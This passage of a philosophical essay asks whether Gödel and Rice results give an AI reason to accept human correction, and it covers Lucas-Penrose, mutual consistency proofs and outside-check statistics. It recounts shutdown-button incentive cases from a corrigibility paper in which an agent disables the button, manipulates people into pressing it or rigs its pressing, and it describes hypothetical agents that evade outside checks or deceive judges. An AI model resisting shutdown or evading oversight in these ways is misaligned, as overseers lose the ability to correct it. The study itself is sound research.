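| Work | Judge | What the judge has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Any algorithm | Whether running a given program on a given input harms humans |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Any algorithm, including another AI | Whether a program's behaviour belongs to a chosen set, now or after a rewrite |
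| Hasan | Any sound formal theory | That one output complies with a written policy |
| Majumdar | The system's own theory | Whether a sentence of arithmetic is true |
| Melo and colleagues | Any algorithm | Whether a given function approves of every output |

Of these, only Majumdar's paper is about a system examining itself. Spivack's theorem also applies to verification from outside, although he presents it as a limit on self-certification and writes that it doesn't constrain outside verification. The certifier he rules out would have to judge every case correctly, and an outside program that could do this would also solve the halting problem. A system that only has to certify itself must judge just one case, and some programs can do so correctly, such as one that only prints "I am not dangerous".

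None of the proofs is about good values. In Gumbau Mezquita's paper, an alignment property is any set of behaviours that includes some and excludes others, so "always outputs an even number", "keeps every promise" and "breaks every promise" all qualify. A verifier for any property is also a verifier for its opposite, so the theorem limits our ability to recognise bad systems as much as good ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites a later version of Gumbau Mezquita's paper that has "safety" in its title instead of "alignment".

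We can find out what some agents value despite Rice's theorem. Keeper and Breaker, for example, have their definitions of a good act written into their code, where anyone can read them. The theorem applies to whether a program's behaviour will always conform to such a definition, which is a separate question from whether the definition is a good one.

Melo and colleagues take the judge function as given and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. They also note that the same method can produce a provably misaligned system. If the judge function accepted only broken promises, the filter would guarantee that Breaker never keeps one.

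## Whether an outside judge is better placed

An AI's inability to verify its own values gives it a reason to let people correct them only if people are better placed than the AI to judge those values. Incompleteness supports that conclusion only if it applies to the AI and not to people. But if the theorems limit every reasoner, they limit people too, and if people are exempt because their beliefs don't form a formal theory, a language model is exempt for the same reason.

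### Lucas's argument about minds and machines

The best-known argument for such a difference concerns arithmetic. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, considered a machine that produces theorems about numbers. It follows fixed rules, so we could write its operations as proofs in some formal theory T. If T is consistent, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine never produces G. But a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

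Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he finds a sentence that it can't produce. If the opponent adds that sentence as an axiom, or even adds a routine that keeps adding such sentences, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

Hilary Putnam raised the main objection before Lucas published. Gödel's argument shows only that if T is consistent, G is true, and T also proves this conditional. To assert G outright, a person has to know that T is consistent. Lucas accepted that he needed this premise, and thought we could say that a machine built to model us is consistent, provided that we are.

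Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent theory proves everything. This fairly describes how people behave, but withdrawing the contradictions we notice doesn't show that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

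He added that a mind can have good informal arguments for its own consistency. But a program can also gain confidence without proof. For example, the logical inductor becomes more confident, as n grows, that PA has no contradiction of up to 10ⁿ symbols.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes two further replies. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that we might be machines too complicated for us to write down our own Gödel sentences. Carlson's result about truthful machines, described earlier, shows that this position is coherent, since such a machine can know that it is truthful without knowing which program it runs. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. Even with their help, he would still need to know that the theory is consistent.

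The other reply, from C. Whiteley in 1962, uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently. That doesn't make them generally superior to Lucas, since we can write a similar sentence about anyone.

A machine can have the same kind of advantage over another machine. PA doesn't prove its own Gödel sentence, G, but PA + Con(PA) does. Lucas knew that a second machine could answer a question the first could not, but he thought this irrelevant because he wanted to know whether any single machine could match a mind. It is relevant to choosing a judge, because if the judge's task is to recognise that G is true, a program with one more axiom can do it as well as a person.

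### Penrose's version and Gödel's own

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. His 1994 version goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal theory F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures my reasoning.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ doesn't prove that sentence.
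5. But on my supposition F′ captures my reasoning, so it should prove the sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal theory captures my reasoning.

David Chalmers thought step 2 was the weakest, because the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Montague's theorem, from the section on Tarski, produces a similar contradiction without assuming that the judge is a machine. If Penrose's premises are already inconsistent, the contradiction at step 5 is no reason to reject step 1. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro found that the argument seems to need an unrestricted truth predicate, which would make its premises inconsistent.

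It is also doubtful that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he meant only the truths they regard as "unassailable". But Kempe's proof may well have seemed unassailable for those eleven years, and Drew McDermott, one of Penrose's critics, thought the term too vague to help.

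In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his own belief in this. He listed many technical errors, such as confusing consistency with the stronger condition in Gödel's original theorem. These errors alone didn't undermine the conclusion, so Feferman also examined how a person is supposed to know that a theory is sound.

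Penrose answered that we understand what the axioms are about and see that they are true. Feferman objected that this is highly problematic for set theory, where it isn't clear that the axioms describe one definite collection of objects. He also pointed out that proof theory can give us reason to believe G without such insight, by reducing the consistency of one theory to that of another.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In his 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. He seems to have favoured the first possibility, but claimed to have established only the disjunction. If the second is true, some questions are beyond people as well as machines, so the disjunction alone doesn't show that human judges have an advantage.

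George Boolos, in remarks that Feferman quotes, questioned whether Gödel's theorem implies that if the mind is a machine, some truths have no proof that a human could conceive. The theorem shows that a machine meeting certain conditions can't print a certain sentence, and applying that to human minds takes a further step. Boolos thought it unclear what it would mean for a mind to *be* a Turing machine, and if a machine merely represents the mind, someone still has to specify how.

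Even if Lucas was right and a person could see that the Gödel sentences of Keeper's and Breaker's theories are both true, they would be no closer to knowing whether promises are worth keeping.

*Gödel's Theorem* (2005), the logician Torkel Franzén's book about mistakes of this kind, suggests three tests for applying the theorem outside mathematics. The "system" must be a formal theory in the logician's sense, which excludes, for example, the Bible and legal constitutions. It must contain enough arithmetic. And the conclusion must be about the theory's arithmetical part, because the theorem guarantees an undecided sentence only there. A physical theory that includes arithmetic will leave some statement about numbers undecided, but it might still answer every question about the physical world.

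An argument from incompleteness to human correction fails the third test even if the AI is a proof-based agent that passes the first two. Franzén also warned against treating the second theorem as a source of doubt, since it gives us no reason to doubt a theory's consistency if we don't already.

### When one theory certifies another

An outside theory can prove T consistent, which T itself can't do. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, for instance. But we can rely on that proof only as far as we trust ZFC.

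*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, discusses why a proof of ZFC's consistency in a stronger theory would hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC. The stronger theory contains all of ZFC's axioms, so if ZFC is inconsistent, the stronger theory is inconsistent too and proves everything, including that ZFC is consistent. An outside judge who relied on the stronger theory would therefore approve ZFC even if the sceptic's doubts were correct.

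The outside theory doesn't have to contain the one it certifies. For example, the theory in which Gentzen proved PA consistent doesn't prove everything that PA does. Feferman's test for progress is whether we have more compelling reasons to accept the outside theory than the one it certifies. By this test, logicians have made progress by reducing some nonconstructive theories, which can prove that something exists without showing how to construct it, to constructive ones.

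One might hope that an AI and its overseer could vouch for each other. If both are consistent theories of the usual kind, they can't. Let S and T be theories that contain PA, with computable axioms and standard provability predicates, and suppose that each proves the other consistent. Then:

1. T has a proof of Con(S). S can check that proof, so S proves "T proves Con(S)".
2. If S is inconsistent, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S, and T can confirm this by checking the number. S can prove that T would be able to do so. So S proves "if S is inconsistent, T proves that S is inconsistent".
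3. Together these mean that S proves "if S is inconsistent, T is inconsistent", because T would prove both Con(S) and its negation.
4. S also proves Con(T), so it proves Con(S).
5. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

The same argument with S and T exchanged shows that T is inconsistent too. Step 2 relies on the fact that a theory containing PA proves every true statement of the form "some number has property P", if a program can check P. Feferman lists this fact among the basic ones behind Gödel's theorems.

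A larger circle of judges fails for the same reason. If A certifies B and B certifies C, the first three steps show that A can certify C directly. We can therefore shorten any circle until only two theories remain. A finite chain without a circle ends in a theory that no other member certifies, like the chain of supervisors in the previous section.

At most one of the two parties can therefore prove the other consistent, and it needn't be the human overseer. If the overseer reasons in PA and the AI in ZFC, the AI can prove PA consistent, but the overseer can't prove ZFC consistent. If the right to correct others depended on such proofs, the AI would have the right to correct the overseer.

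A proof of consistency also does not help a judge choose between Keeper and Breaker. To choose, the judge needs a view about promises, and a judge who shares Breaker's view will prefer Breaker.

### Checks that make different mistakes

People had good reasons for outside checks long before Gödel. Authors miss misprints in their own work because they read what they meant to write. A company hires an outside auditor because the person who made an error in the accounts may repeat it when checking them. An outsider who tends to make different mistakes can catch such errors without being smarter or more reliable in general.

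The problem is worse for values, because an agent can use its own values as the standard for checking them. The machine with a table of 1,000 acts passed its own check even though it approved of torment. Someone else reading the table might notice that entry immediately.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of agents have flawed values, and that agents with sound values pass any check 95 percent of the time. Agents with flawed values pass a self-check 90 percent of the time, but an outside check only 30 percent of the time. For 1,000 agents, the results are:

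| | Self-check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agents that pass, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Flawed agents that pass, out of 200 | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that an agent is flawed if it passes | 19.1% | 7.3% |
| Chance that an agent is flawed if it fails | 33.3% | 77.8% |

Passing the self-check is very weak evidence against a flaw. It lowers the chance of one only from 20 percent to about 19, while passing the outside check lowers it to about 7 percent.

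The last row matters more for correction. If people change the values of all 180 agents that fail the outside check, they repair 140 flawed agents and may damage 40 sound ones. That is worth doing unless damaging a sound agent is more than 3.5 times as bad as repairing a flawed one is good. Only 20 of the 60 agents that fail the self-check are flawed, so changing all 60 is worth doing only if repairing a flawed agent is more than twice as good as damaging a sound one is bad.

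These results depend on how often the judge passes sound and flawed agents, and being outside the agent doesn't guarantee that the judge can distinguish them well. Suppose a second AI with the same training does the checking, and it passes 90 percent of flawed agents because it shares their blind spots. Its approval is then no better evidence than a self-check. The same is true of a human judge if the flawed agents are good at deceiving people. If a judge passes flawed agents as often as sound ones, a pass is no evidence that an agent is sound.

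Adding judges helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws. If two outside judges each have the error rates in the table and err independently, an agent that passes both has about a 2.4 percent chance of being flawed. If the second judge always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 7.3 percent.

An agent could apply this reasoning to itself. If it cares about having sound values and accepts the figures in the table, it should give a failed outside check much more weight than its own approval. It has to rely on its own judgment to accept the figures, but people also rely on their own judgment when they decide to trust a doctor's diagnosis over how they feel.

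### The reasons people give for accepting correction

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though it has reasons to resist. Among other things, it must tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, and build only corrigible successors.

They gave two reasons for wanting this. As an AI's goals become more complex, programmers are less likely to specify them perfectly the first time. And an agent that maximises a utility function will usually try to keep that function, because it expects to achieve its present goals better if it keeps pursuing them. Neither reason relies on Gödel's or Löb's theorem.

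The second reason also weakens the inference from self-doubt to acceptance. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may resist correction even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it different goals. Breaker could know that its makers wanted Keeper. A proof that Breaker can't verify its values would give it no reason to stop breaking promises, since it values broken promises and not verification.

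Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't necessarily help either. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what produces it. It might carefully investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it doesn't doubt that inner satisfaction is the right goal.

Soares and colleagues studied a simple form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running, and its designers give it a fixed amount of utility for shutting down when someone presses the button. If that amount is 2, the agent has a reason to disable the button. If it is 20, the agent has a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The designers could add an adjustment that always makes shutting down and continuing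 to run equally valuable to the agent, but this creates new problems.

For example, suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it gets 5 units on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, and the adjustment would make being shut down worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It also won't give up even a fraction of a unit to make sure the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

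These incentive problems would arise even for an agent that could prove its own consistency. Nayebi (2026) restates the requirements as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value, because the system only has to stay open to correction if it goes wrong.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. In its announcement, the company asks the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and to put this ahead of their other ethical aims when the two conflict. Its reason is that current models may do harm because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or too little understanding of the context. It doesn't claim that oversight is ultimately more important than ethics.

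The announcement prioritizes oversight during the current period of AI development, for reasons that don't involve incompleteness. Its case would weaken if models became more reliable or people found better ways to check their values. An argument based on the second incompleteness theorem would not weaken with such progress, because the theorem will apply to any future theory that meets its hypotheses. The theorem would also apply to any overseer whose reasoning met those hypotheses.

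Anthropic chose to explain its reasons to the models, hoping they will apply them sensibly in new situations. This could work for a model that already wants good values and worries that it might not have them. It would not persuade Breaker, which could accept every figure in the table above and still prefer to avoid the outside check. The company acknowledges that training may not produce the values it intends, and it also uses evaluations and tools for examining how the models work internally. Those checks can be useful even when the model doesn't care whether its values are good.
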